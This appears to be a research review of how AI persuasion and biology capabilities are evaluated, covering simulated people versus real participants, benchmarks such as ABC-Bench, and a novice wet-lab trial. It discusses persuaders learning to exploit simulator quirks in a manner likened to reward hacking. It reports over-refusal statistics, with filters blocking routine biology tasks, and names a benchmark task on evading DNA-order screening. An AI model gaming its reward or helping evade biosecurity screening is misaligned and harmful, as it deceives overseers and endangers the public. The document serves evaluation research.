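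The researchers sorted 84 of these records into two groups. In the first group, of 44 records, beliefs moved by about 4 points on average. In the other 40, beliefs shifted by about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. The sorting method divides any data into groups, so it doesn't show that there are two kinds of people. Moore and colleagues say the split mostly reflects how far people's beliefs moved, and that they would need more data to separate subtler patterns.

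In one study, the simulated person stores its beliefs in a Bayesian network, which links a proposition to other beliefs that affect it. The study includes networks for 27 propositions, with an average of 3.45 belief nodes each. For "Social media are making people stupid", one related belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans.

At each turn, the simulator first uses a language model to split the persuader's message into separate claims. The model records which beliefs each claim concerns, whether the claim supports the persuader's side, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority. The program then adjusts the network, giving more weight to relevant claims and to the style of argument that this persona responds to. Finally, a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

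Suppose the simulated person thinks there is a 40% chance that short videos reduce attention spans. It would put the chance that social media make people stupid at 70% if short videos have this effect and 20% if they don't. Its overall probability that social media make people stupid is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. If the persuader cites a study that raises the probability for short videos to 60%, the overall probability rises to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50, even though the message didn't mention stupidity.

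The researchers compared this simulator with two simpler ones, a plainly prompted language model and one that had a description of the network in its prompt but no program to update it.

| Measure | Belief network | Plain prompt | Prompt describing the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, out of 100 (real people: 80.0) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| Error in predicting people's final beliefs and changes (using other people as predictors: 0.151) | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
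| Difference in movement when the persuader argues for and against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats its position | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 |

The human-likeness scores suggest that the updating program matters, since describing the network in the prompt didn't help. But another language model, GPT-5.4, assigned these scores after reading the conversations and belief ratings. It gave real people only 80, so the scores partly measure how well a conversation matched GPT-5.4's standard for human behaviour. A simulator that scores 81 meets that standard about as well as people do, but may still behave differently from them.

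So far, a language model has rated the belief network as more human, but the network has predicted human beliefs only slightly better than the plain prompt. Prediction error doesn't depend on a judge's impression. To measure it, 76 people rated their related beliefs before and after discussing a single proposition, and each simulator started from the same beliefs. The network's error was lower by about a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale, and Moore and colleagues treat this as a pilot result.

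Its advantage is clearer in the other two rows. In one pair of conversations, the simulator with the network in its prompt started with a belief of 0.01 that felons should regain the vote, and the persuader moved it to 0.93. When it started at 0.99 and the persuader argued against, its belief didn't change. The plain model's belief also shifted when the persuader only repeated one sentence stating that the proposition was true or false. In one case about internet censorship, this repetition moved its belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5's arguments had almost no effect.

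People would probably resist such a crude persuader, but the study didn't test this because its human participants talked only to GPT-5. The human data also cast doubt on one of the network's three personas, which responds only to appeals to authority. In the human conversations, such appeals were associated with smaller belief changes. This was only a correlation, and some individuals may still respond well to authority.

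The choice of simulator changed the ranking of the persuaders. Moore and colleagues tested five advanced models and the one-sentence persuader on all three simulators. The one-sentence persuader ranked last against the belief network, second against the plain prompt and first against the prompt that described the network. Gemini 3.1 Pro also looked much less persuasive against the belief network than against the other two. A tester who used only prompted models would have concluded that repeating a position works better than most arguments that advanced models can produce.

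### Persuaders tuned to a simulator

These differences become more serious when developers train a persuader on simulated people. If training rewards every rise in the simulated person's belief, the persuader learns whatever produces that rise, whether or not it would work on humans. A persuader trained against the plain prompt might learn to repeat itself instead of arguing. Moore and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the intended task.

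Other quirks would be harder to spot. A persuader might learn that a simulator gives in more easily on one side of a political question, or that a particular phrase makes the underlying language model agreeable. Han and colleagues have already trained a program that infers a client's profile from the conversation, which improved persuasion on Ψ-Bench. The program may have learned something about people, or only how DeepSeek-v3.2 writes when it follows a profile.

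Training on a wider range of simulated people makes any one quirk less useful to exploit. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade decision-makers with different rules for changing their beliefs. These models produced 2.5% to 12% more belief change than models trained only against Bayesian decision-makers, even when the target was GPT-5-mini, a separate language model. But this variety can't remove quirks that all language models share, and a test on GPT-5-mini can't reveal them.

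Testing a persuader on a second language model is a weak check. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced their simulated person's GPT model with a Claude model in two tests, the rankings stayed similar, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. But when Moore and colleagues changed how the simulated person worked, the one-sentence persuader fell from first or second place to last.

A better check is to test the persuader on a simulator with a different design that wasn't used in its training. Suppose training raises a persuader's average effect by 20 points on the simulator it trained on but by only 3 on the other one. Most of the improvement probably came from the first simulator's quirks. The remaining 3 points could still come from something the two simulators share, so the tester needs human participants to find out whether that gain carries over to people.

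Simulators can also make a persuader look less dangerous than it is. The belief network doesn't model trust between people or how they react when an argument threatens their identity, and its conversations last only four turns. It would capture little of the persuasive ability of a model that works mainly by earning people's trust over several weeks.

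## How simulated people compare with real ones

Whether simulated people can stand in for real ones depends on what the tester wants to learn. Estimating how much a persuader changes an audience's beliefs requires simulated people whose average change matches that of real people. A simulator used to find the most persuasive of several models only has to rank them correctly, even if it overstates every model's effect. Testers concerned about a few very susceptible people need simulated people to vary in susceptibility as much as real people do. Those studying how a persuader handles resistance need simulated conversations to unfold as real ones do.

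### Matching the average and missing the rest

Suppose persuaders A and B each talk to four real people. A moves them by 0, 0, 8 and 24 points, and B by 0, 0, 4 and 12. Each persuader then talks to four simulated people. A moves every one of them by 4 points, and B moves every one by 8.

| Measure | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Average change over both persuaders | 6 | 6 |
| Average change with A | 8 | 4 |
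| Average change with B | 4 | 8 |
| Smallest and largest individual change | 0 and 24 | 4 and 8 |
| Average change after the first, second and third message | 9, 7, 6 | 2, 4, 6 |

This simulator's overall average matches that of real people, so a tester who checked only the average would miss its errors. The simulation makes the less dangerous persuader look more dangerous, and it doesn't show that one person moved by 24 points. It also gets the timing wrong. Real people changed their minds after one message and then drifted partway back, so a persuader that sends a single message would look much weaker in the simulation than it is.

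Researchers often summarise agreement with a correlation, r, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly. Like the rank correlation for cyber ranges, it ignores scale, so r can be 1 even if every prediction is double the real value.

### Predictions of survey experiments

The most favourable evidence comes from experiments in which people read a short text and answer questions. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) covers 70 such experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. All were preregistered (the plan was fixed in advance) and used nationally representative samples in the United States. The researchers gave GPT-4 profiles of imaginary Americans, asked how each would respond to the texts, and compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

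*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues that preceded the published version, reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the results of real experiments. For unpublished studies, whose results GPT-4 could not have memorised, the correlation was 0.90. *Can large language models help predict results*, by Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), reported a smaller test based on one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

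In a commentary on the 70 experiments, the economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. The German newspaper taz reports in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* that human forecasters also overestimate effects. A tester could correct GPT-4's predictions by halving them, but only if it also overestimated effects twofold for new topics and kinds of message.

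Correlations were also lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, although they were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A high correlation over 70 unrelated experiments may partly reflect that people are easier to persuade on some topics than on others. Choosing between rival messages on one topic is harder, and it is closer to what a tester does when comparing persuaders. The messages were also fixed texts, whereas a persuader in a conversation can adapt to the simulated person's quirks.

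*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts to predict the responses of individual people. In one, researchers interviewed 1,000 people and built a simulated version of each. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. For example, if a person repeated 80% of their original answers, the simulation would match 68% of those answers. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study in which such "digital twins" did not yet replicate the views of the people they modelled.

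Hullman and colleagues also cite several comparisons in which simulated answers varied less than human ones. Training can help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants. Their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% better in studies left out of its training data.

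### Simulated customers at a service desk

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real people in conversation, using τ-bench's online shop, which works like the benchmark's airline desk. The researchers first ran a GPT-4o agent five times on each task with a simulated customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four tasks, and most groups had about 40 participants.

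Because of how the team chose the tasks, the agent's success rate with simulated customers averages 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, so the averages nearly agree. To see what they hide, the team compared the rates at each level of difficulty:

error = Σ wᵢ × |success with people at level i − success with simulated customers at level i|

Here wᵢ is the share of human conversations at level i. The error for American participants was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded with the simulated customer 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0% of people.

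Chance may account for part of this. A task with a true success rate of 30% will fail all five runs about 17% of the time. Some of the "impossible" tasks probably failed every run by chance, and people would have done better on them even if the simulator had been perfect.

The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, with an error of 11.7 points, and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an error of 20.3 points. Chance in the five runs cannot explain the difference between the groups, because the team compared every group with the same runs. Testing with a simulator that fits one group reasonably well can miss an agent's failures with another.

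The agent's success rate also depended on which model played the customer. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team then read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but for only 24.5% of those with people. Real customers caused most of the failures in their own conversations, often by misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. A developer who relied on the simulation would put too much work into fixing the agent's mistakes and too little into helping confused customers.

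*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers were more alike and more cooperative than the real people. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong.

### Customers who did not buy

In both studies, researchers told the participants what to want. A participant told to return a pair of shoes never decides to keep them, so these studies can't show whether simulated people make decisions as real people do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied customers who were deciding whether to spend their own money. A Chinese matchmaking service used an AI agent to sell its services to parents of unmarried adults, and 793 of 2,790 conversations ended in a payment.

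Chen took 374 of these conversations, 193 with buyers and 181 with non-buyers, and chose up to three points in each. At each point, a language model used the customer's profile and the real conversation so far to write the customer's next message. A judge model then rated both the real message and the simulated one from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

The simulated messages were closer to a purchase than the real ones, by an average of 0.09 points for eventual buyers and 0.40 points for non-buyers. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages and considered the offer in 21.9%, while their simulated versions resisted in 13.5% and considered it in 40.1%. In one case, the real parent wrote only that they were busy, while the simulated parent asked about the price. Despite the small average error for buyers, simulated buyers considered the offer in 46.6% of messages, compared with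 33.7% for real ones.

Because of these errors, a persuader trained on the simulation would learn that sales pitches work much better than they do. After the agent made a pitch, 75.2% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45.3% of real ones.

To make the simulated customers less keen, Chen told them they could be bored, curt or impatient. The average error over all customers fell from +0.24 to −0.04, but simulated non-buyers were still slightly too keen (+0.10), and simulated buyers were now too reluctant (−0.19). The gap between the two groups hardly changed. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested but not which customers should be, and that prompting can't fix this.

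The gap would also appear with a perfect simulator, so that conclusion is too strong. Suppose two customers have had identical conversations so far. One has decided to buy and writes an eager message, which scores 3. The other has lost interest and writes a cold one, which scores 1. A simulator given only the conversation can't tell them apart. If it writes each kind of message half the time, it matches their mix of messages exactly, but its average of 2 is one point too low for the buyer and one point too high for the non-buyer. The original error of +0.24 and the exaggerated response to sales pitches are stronger evidence of a fault, because neither depends on knowing who will buy. The instruction removed most of the original error, but Chen does not report its effect on the response to sales pitches.

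Despite its title, the study also doesn't measure customers walking away, because Chen compared messages only at points where the real customer had replied. The data come from one company in one country, and no human checked the judge's labels. The results were similar when a model from another developer was used, first as the customer and then as the judge, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain them.

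### When a simulation counts as evidence

Hullman and colleagues distinguish between using simulated people to decide what to test on real participants and using them instead of participants. The first use is less risky. A tester with 50 versions of a persuasive prompt could try them all on simulated people, then test the best five on real ones. If the simulator is wrong, the tester wastes some participants or overlooks a good version, but the final result still comes from real people.

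In the largest replication that Hullman and colleagues review, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published experiments. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, depending on the model. In the worst case, a significant simulated result gives almost no evidence about whether the effect is real.

The second use requires two conditions. The first is that the model did not see the experiments, or others of the kind the researcher wants to generalise to, during training. Otherwise its accuracy on known studies may come from memory and not carry over to new ones. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can usually check this only by choosing studies newer than the model.

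The other condition is that the averages used to calculate the result stay the same when the simulator replaces people. Even small errors can violate this condition, because they may be related to what the researcher is comparing. In the example with persuaders A and B, the simulator was 4 points too low for A and 4 points too high for B. These errors average to zero but reverse the comparison. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but the estimate based on its labels was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

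To confirm the second condition, a researcher would need the human data that the simulator was supposed to replace. Hullman and colleagues therefore consider agreement in earlier studies useful for exploration but insufficient for testing a hypothesis. A developer's claim that a new model is no more persuasive than the last one is such a hypothesis, and a simulator's errors may well differ between the two models. In PersuasionTrace, for example, a persuader that only repeated itself came first or last depending on the simulator.

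### Calibrating with a human sample

Hullman and colleagues prefer to combine many simulated responses with a smaller number of human ones. The researcher records how n people respond, simulates those same people, and also simulates N others from the same population. In prediction-powered inference, one of the methods they describe, the estimated average is

θ = mean(Y) − λ × [mean(f, same n people) − mean(f, N others)]

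Y stands for the human responses and f for the simulated ones. The factor λ sets the weight of the simulated responses, and the researcher chooses it to make the estimate as precise as possible.

Suppose a persuader moves 100 people by an average of 6 points. Simulated versions of the same people move by an average of 11, and 1,000 other simulated people move by an average of 12. With λ = 1, the estimate is 6 − (11 − 12) = 7. With λ = 0.5 it is 6.5, and with λ = 0 it is the human average of 6. The simulator's 5-point exaggeration cancels out because it affects both simulated averages. The remaining 1-point difference suggests that the 100 participants may have been slightly harder to persuade than the population they came from.

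Even a badly biased simulator therefore won't bias the result, as long as it was not trained on the human sample and the two groups come from the same population. But it adds precision only if it predicts which people will change more than others. In the simplest case, with unlimited simulated people and the best λ, n participants give the same precision as n / (1 − r²) participants would without the simulator, where r is the correlation between real and simulated responses. At Ψ-Bench's correlation of about 0.45, 100 participants would give the precision of about 125.

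The gains have been modest in practice. One team added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another team gained up to 14% in two large surveys. Hullman and colleagues point out that by the time researchers have enough human data to estimate the simulator's errors, they may not need the simulator. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows when several such methods improve precision and provides software for dividing a budget between participants and simulations.

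Persuasion tests have an extra difficulty because a correction estimated with one persuader may be wrong for the next. The tester therefore needs conversations between real people and each model, which removes much of the simulation's cost advantage and exposes people to the persuader it was meant to keep away from them.

### Human experiments as the reference

The largest human experiments on AI persuasion involve AISI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that argued for one side, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and control groups had no such conversation.

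The average persuasive effect was about 9 points, and the most persuasive setup reached about 16. Conversations moved people 41% to 52% more than a short written message from the same model. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and better prompts raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

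A simulator should reproduce more than the average from these results. Its simulated people should respond more to a conversation than to a single message, and only slightly more to personalised arguments than to non-personalised ones. Ψ-Bench's simulated clients may respond too strongly to personalised arguments, but Ψ-Bench and the *Science* study differ in too many ways to compare directly.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a rating because it costs the donor money. People can change a rating to be polite, or because they have guessed what the researchers expect.

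### Paid participants and everyday influence

Experiments with volunteers differ from real-world persuasion in several ways, most of which probably make persuasion look easier than it is. Participants have agreed to take part and are paid to stay, and nobody argues the other side while the AI is talking. During an election campaign, a voter may hear from both sides, and two equally persuasive chatbots on opposite sides could largely cancel out each other's effects.

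The participants in the *Science* study were arguably less captive than their payment suggests. They had to complete only two exchanges with the model but continued for about seven on average. Many people also start conversations with chatbots themselves, so the experiment is a better model of a biased assistant than of an unwanted message. The lack of opposition matters less when researchers compare two persuaders under the same conditions than when they predict how many votes a campaign would change.

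Studying only short conversations could overstate or understate how persuasive an AI is. An effect measured immediately may fade. Among participants in the *Science* study who were contacted again after a month, 36% to 42% of the effect remained, so a change of 9 points would shrink to between 3 and 4. But conversations of a few minutes, whether with real or simulated people, also miss any influence an AI could gain by building trust over weeks, and a single follow-up can't show how the effects of repeated conversations add up.

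Chen's matchmaking customers had real motives, could leave at any time and risked their own money. But the company did not randomly assign any of them to a control group without a sales agent. Some of the 793 buyers would probably have paid anyway, so researchers can use the records to study how people behave while someone is trying to persuade them, but not to count how many the agent persuaded. The AISI experiments can measure the AI's effect, but in a setting less like ordinary life. A simulated person that matched both kinds of data would be more credible than one that matched either alone.

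## Simulated laboratory work and its checks in real laboratories

Biologists do much of their work at a computer. They design DNA, order materials, plan experiments, program robots and interpret results, and an AI agent can attempt all of these tasks in a simulated environment. Biologists do the rest at the bench in a wet lab, where the outcome also depends on how well someone handles the samples. Tasks done wholly on a computer are called in silico, and testers need to check the results in a wet lab before drawing conclusions about physical work.

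### What software can represent

Some laboratory tasks are easy to simulate because the real task is also done on a computer. A scientist who designs a piece of DNA produces a text file, and a program can check whether a manufacturer could make the DNA. The same applies to analysing a data set or writing instructions for a laboratory robot. Ordering materials is harder to simulate because the environment needs a stand-in for the supplier, who may ask questions or turn the customer away.

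*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested how well seven models could choose and run specialised biological software. Many scored around 80% when asked which program performs a given function, but all of them did worse when the question described a research situation and they had to work out what kind of program it called for. The agents could operate two such programs, but most did so inconsistently, and many failures came from mishandled data. Adding biological detail to the instructions didn't reliably help.

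Troubleshooting can be partly simulated. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. Older benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, so they may leave out the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday lab work. But even in the newer tasks, the agent is given evidence that someone else collected, whereas a person at the bench has to notice that a liquid looks cloudy or that a pipette feels wrong before they can ask for help.

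A simulator could include handling errors by spoiling samples at random, but the tester would have to know how often to do it. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and a novice has a 5% chance of ruining the sample at each step. The novice then finishes about 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰). If the true chance is 2.5%, the novice finishes about 60%. The result depends mostly on this error rate, which the tester can only get from people working in a laboratory.

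### Why testers use harmless materials

Physical tests replace dangerous materials with harmless ones. A test with a real pathogen could cause an outbreak, and it would teach the participants the skill that the tester is worried about. It would also require a high-containment laboratory, which is unsuitable for novices.

A harmless substitute works well if the steps where people usually fail are the same for both materials. Keeping cells alive, for example, requires clean technique whatever the cells are for. The substitute works less well if the dangerous material is harder to grow or requires protective equipment that makes movements clumsier. Using a substitute also removes an obstacle outside the laboratory, because suppliers have little reason to question an order for harmless DNA. Testers can't run the dangerous version to check, so they have to rely on experts to judge which difficulties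 the two procedures share.

The choice of material also affects whether an AI system completes a task. In the RAND tests, models from the leading closed developers, or the filters around them, often blocked tasks that involved viral proteins. Safeguards interfere less when testers use a fluorescent protein, as Lee and colleagues also did, to measure whether an agent can operate a program. However, the agents' reliability varied with the protein, so success with a harmless one is limited evidence about others.

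### The design of ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench*, which Liu and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published in June 2026, is a set of computer-based tasks built on seven design principles. A biosecurity benchmark should measure abilities that a malicious person could use, without revealing dangerous information. It should test AI systems as agents with tools. Its tasks should cover varied skills and correspond to steps on a pathway to harm. Scoring should be objective and fast enough for testing many models, and preferably done by a program that checks the agent's output. The benchmark should also include a precisely described human comparison group.

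These principles can conflict. Liu and colleagues withheld the instructions for their most sensitive task, so outsiders can't fully reproduce its results.

In the Fragment Design task, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a company could make and that would join into a longer sequence. In the Liquid Handling Robot task, it writes a program that has an inexpensive robot carry out a standard joining procedure. The third task, Screening Evasion, concerns the checks that DNA manufacturers run on customers' orders.

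In the robot task, the agent receives a description of the robot and its materials, and can use a command line, a web search and the manufacturer's robot simulator. It writes a program, runs it in the simulator and uses any error messages to correct it before submitting. A grading program then checks the equipment, amounts, transfers and incubation. It gives partial credit for each criterion, so a set of programs could score 0.9 even if each contained a small mistake that would ruin the experiment.

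Liu and colleagues tested eight models ten times on each task. They left refusals out of the scores and reported them separately.

| Model | Fragment Design (refused) | Screening Evasion (refused) | Liquid Handling Robot (refused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 (0%) | 0.39 (0%) | 0.51 (0%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (52%) | No score (90%) | 0.93 (0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (50%) | No score (100%) | 1.00 (0%) |
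| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (58%) | No score (100%) | 0.90 (0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 (0%) | 0.78 (0%) | 1.00 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 (28%) | No score (100%) | 0.73 (10%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 (0%) | 0.57 (0%) | 0.57 (0%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 (1%) | 0.44 (1%) | 0.73 (0%) |
| Human experts, mean | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The experts had a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, along with at least one year of molecular biology work and two years of Python programming. They spent a total of 175 hours on the tasks, each of which had a five-hour limit and paid $200. Every model with a score beat the median expert.

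The experts' mean scores hide large differences between individuals. On Fragment Design, the mean and the published percentile ranks are consistent with one of the 12 experts earning full marks, four scoring about 0.75 and seven scoring almost nothing. A model could therefore beat the median expert while getting very little right. It is unlikely that more than half of these biologists knew nothing about a common technique, so much of their difficulty probably came from the form of the task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an expert would normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand instead of writing code. The experts also received no feedback between tasks, which might have helped them use their time better. However, their instructions contained more biological hints than the models' instructions did.

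The scores therefore show that agents are better than many biologists at a biological programming exercise, but not that they are better at biology in general. The experts' unfamiliarity with the format matters less when assessing the threat from novices, because a novice who can neither design DNA nor write code could benefit from an agent that does both.

### Refusals and capability scores

Claude Opus 4.6 refused 58% of its Fragment Design attempts and earned full marks on the rest. It scores 1.00 if refusals are left out, ahead of Kimi K2.5, but 0.42 if each refusal counts as zero, as in the comparison of persuasion tests, which puts it well behind Kimi. Using the higher score means assuming that the model would have done equally well on the attempts it refused, which may be wrong if it tended to refuse the harder ones. A tester who wants to show that a model is safe should still use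 the higher score, because someone may find a way around the refusals.

Refusals can also hide changes in ability between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused no Screening Evasion attempts and scored 0.39, but the newer Sonnet 4.6 refused them all. The benchmark therefore can't show whether Sonnet 4.6 was better or worse at the task. The model's developer could find out by testing a version without safeguards, but outside testers often have no access to one.

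Refusals don't reliably indicate which tasks are dangerous. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 "red-team" tasks in which the attached data concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when they develop antivenom. The team tested 16 combinations of model and scaffold, three times on each task.

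Across the 16 combinations, agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the red-team tasks. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from the provider's filters, which can block a request before the model examines the data. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the combinations. This suggests that the filters mostly reacted to alarming words, which are common in legitimate research but mostly absent from the red-team tasks.

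When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of doing it, some recognised slightly more of the hidden hazards. GPT-5.5 and Grok, for example, correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% when asked to carry them out. The team treats this result as preliminary because the filters blocked so many requests that few cases remained.

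Filters distort scores most on long tasks, because a single block can end the whole attempt. If a filter has a 3% chance of stopping an agent at each of 30 steps, the agent will complete only about 40% of its attempts, even if it never makes a mistake.

### Three runs on a real robot

Liu and colleagues tested the robot task in a real laboratory, with OpenAI's o4-mini-high writing the robot's programs. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments assembled the DNA correctly, a higher success rate than the model had achieved in the simulator.

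A person sent the model photographs of the robot's deck and told it where the materials were. The person also tried to run each program and sent any error messages back to the model. Most errors involved the exact names of equipment or commands for the robot's gripper, and the model usually corrected them on the first attempt. Once a program ran without errors, the person made no further changes.

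Liu and colleagues think this feedback explains the higher success rate. In the simulated task, the agent could have obtained the same kind of error messages by running the manufacturer's simulator, but it didn't always check its work thoroughly. Its lower score may therefore have reflected incomplete checking more than a lack of skill. A tester could separate the two by returning error messages automatically and reporting scores before and after the agent's corrections.

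Three successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a system with a 37% success rate would still succeed in all three trials about 5% of the time. The procedure was also standard and used a commercial kit and the supplier's own test material, which makes success more likely than in a new experiment.

The physical check also used a different robot and kit from the simulated task, and its model, o4-mini-high, isn't among the eight in the published table. Three successful programs can't show whether programs that fail in the simulator would also fail on the robot. To learn whether simulator scores predict results at the bench, researchers would have to run a range of programs, including some that the simulator had marked as faulty.

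A much larger project shows that such physical testing is possible, at least for harmless materials. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed more than 36,000 experiments over six rounds, and the team reduced the cost of producing a fluorescent protein by 40%. People chose the goal and set the limits. They also improved some of the materials at the same time as they gave GPT-5 internet access and data analysis tools, so the model's contribution is hard to measure. But robots did the handling, so a lack of manual skill is less likely to stop someone who has access to such a laboratory.

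### Novices in a physical laboratory

The largest test in a real laboratory of whether AI helps beginners is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers, so refusals were less likely to hide how useful they could be.

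Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes accurately, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques. They also had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

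The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the comparison is very sensitive to chance. Two more successes in the model group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasting before the results were known. These groups were also too optimistic, forecasting 12% without models and 27% with them, according to Hong and colleagues. Because the real rates were so much lower than planned, the trial had only about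 a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models didn't help.

Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could complete a task without a model, about 28% could complete it with one, but the true figure might be anywhere from 15% to 52%. A very large average effect is therefore unlikely for these models and participants, but access could have lowered the completion rate, left it unchanged or raised it substantially.

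The model group's advantage was clearer in measures of partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group reached the step. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the model group succeeded about six days earlier.

### Wrong advice and the limits of software tests

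The models helped most with cell culture, a task that depends heavily on practical skill. They helped less with DNA assembly, where participants had to choose the right pieces and materials before doing any physical work. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants who used the models requested their first materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

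If physical handling were the only obstacle, one would expect the opposite. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reached a similar conclusion after SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models. The analysis found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice and that newer models gave more accurate advice. The trial's low success rate may therefore partly reflect a weakness that developers have since reduced and that software tests can measure. Models' high Fragment Design scores on *ABC-Bench*, which measure a related skill, also suggest improvement.

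Better advice might still not produce many more successes. A novice who receives the right materials can still contaminate them. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some techniques more easily by watching than by reading. Testing whether better advice is enough would require a new physical trial.

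The trial also illustrates why high benchmark scores can overstate a model's usefulness. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. An expert wrote those questions and included the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know which details matter and may not recognise a wrong answer. Two-fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph, although one of their cells might have helped a model identify the problem. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

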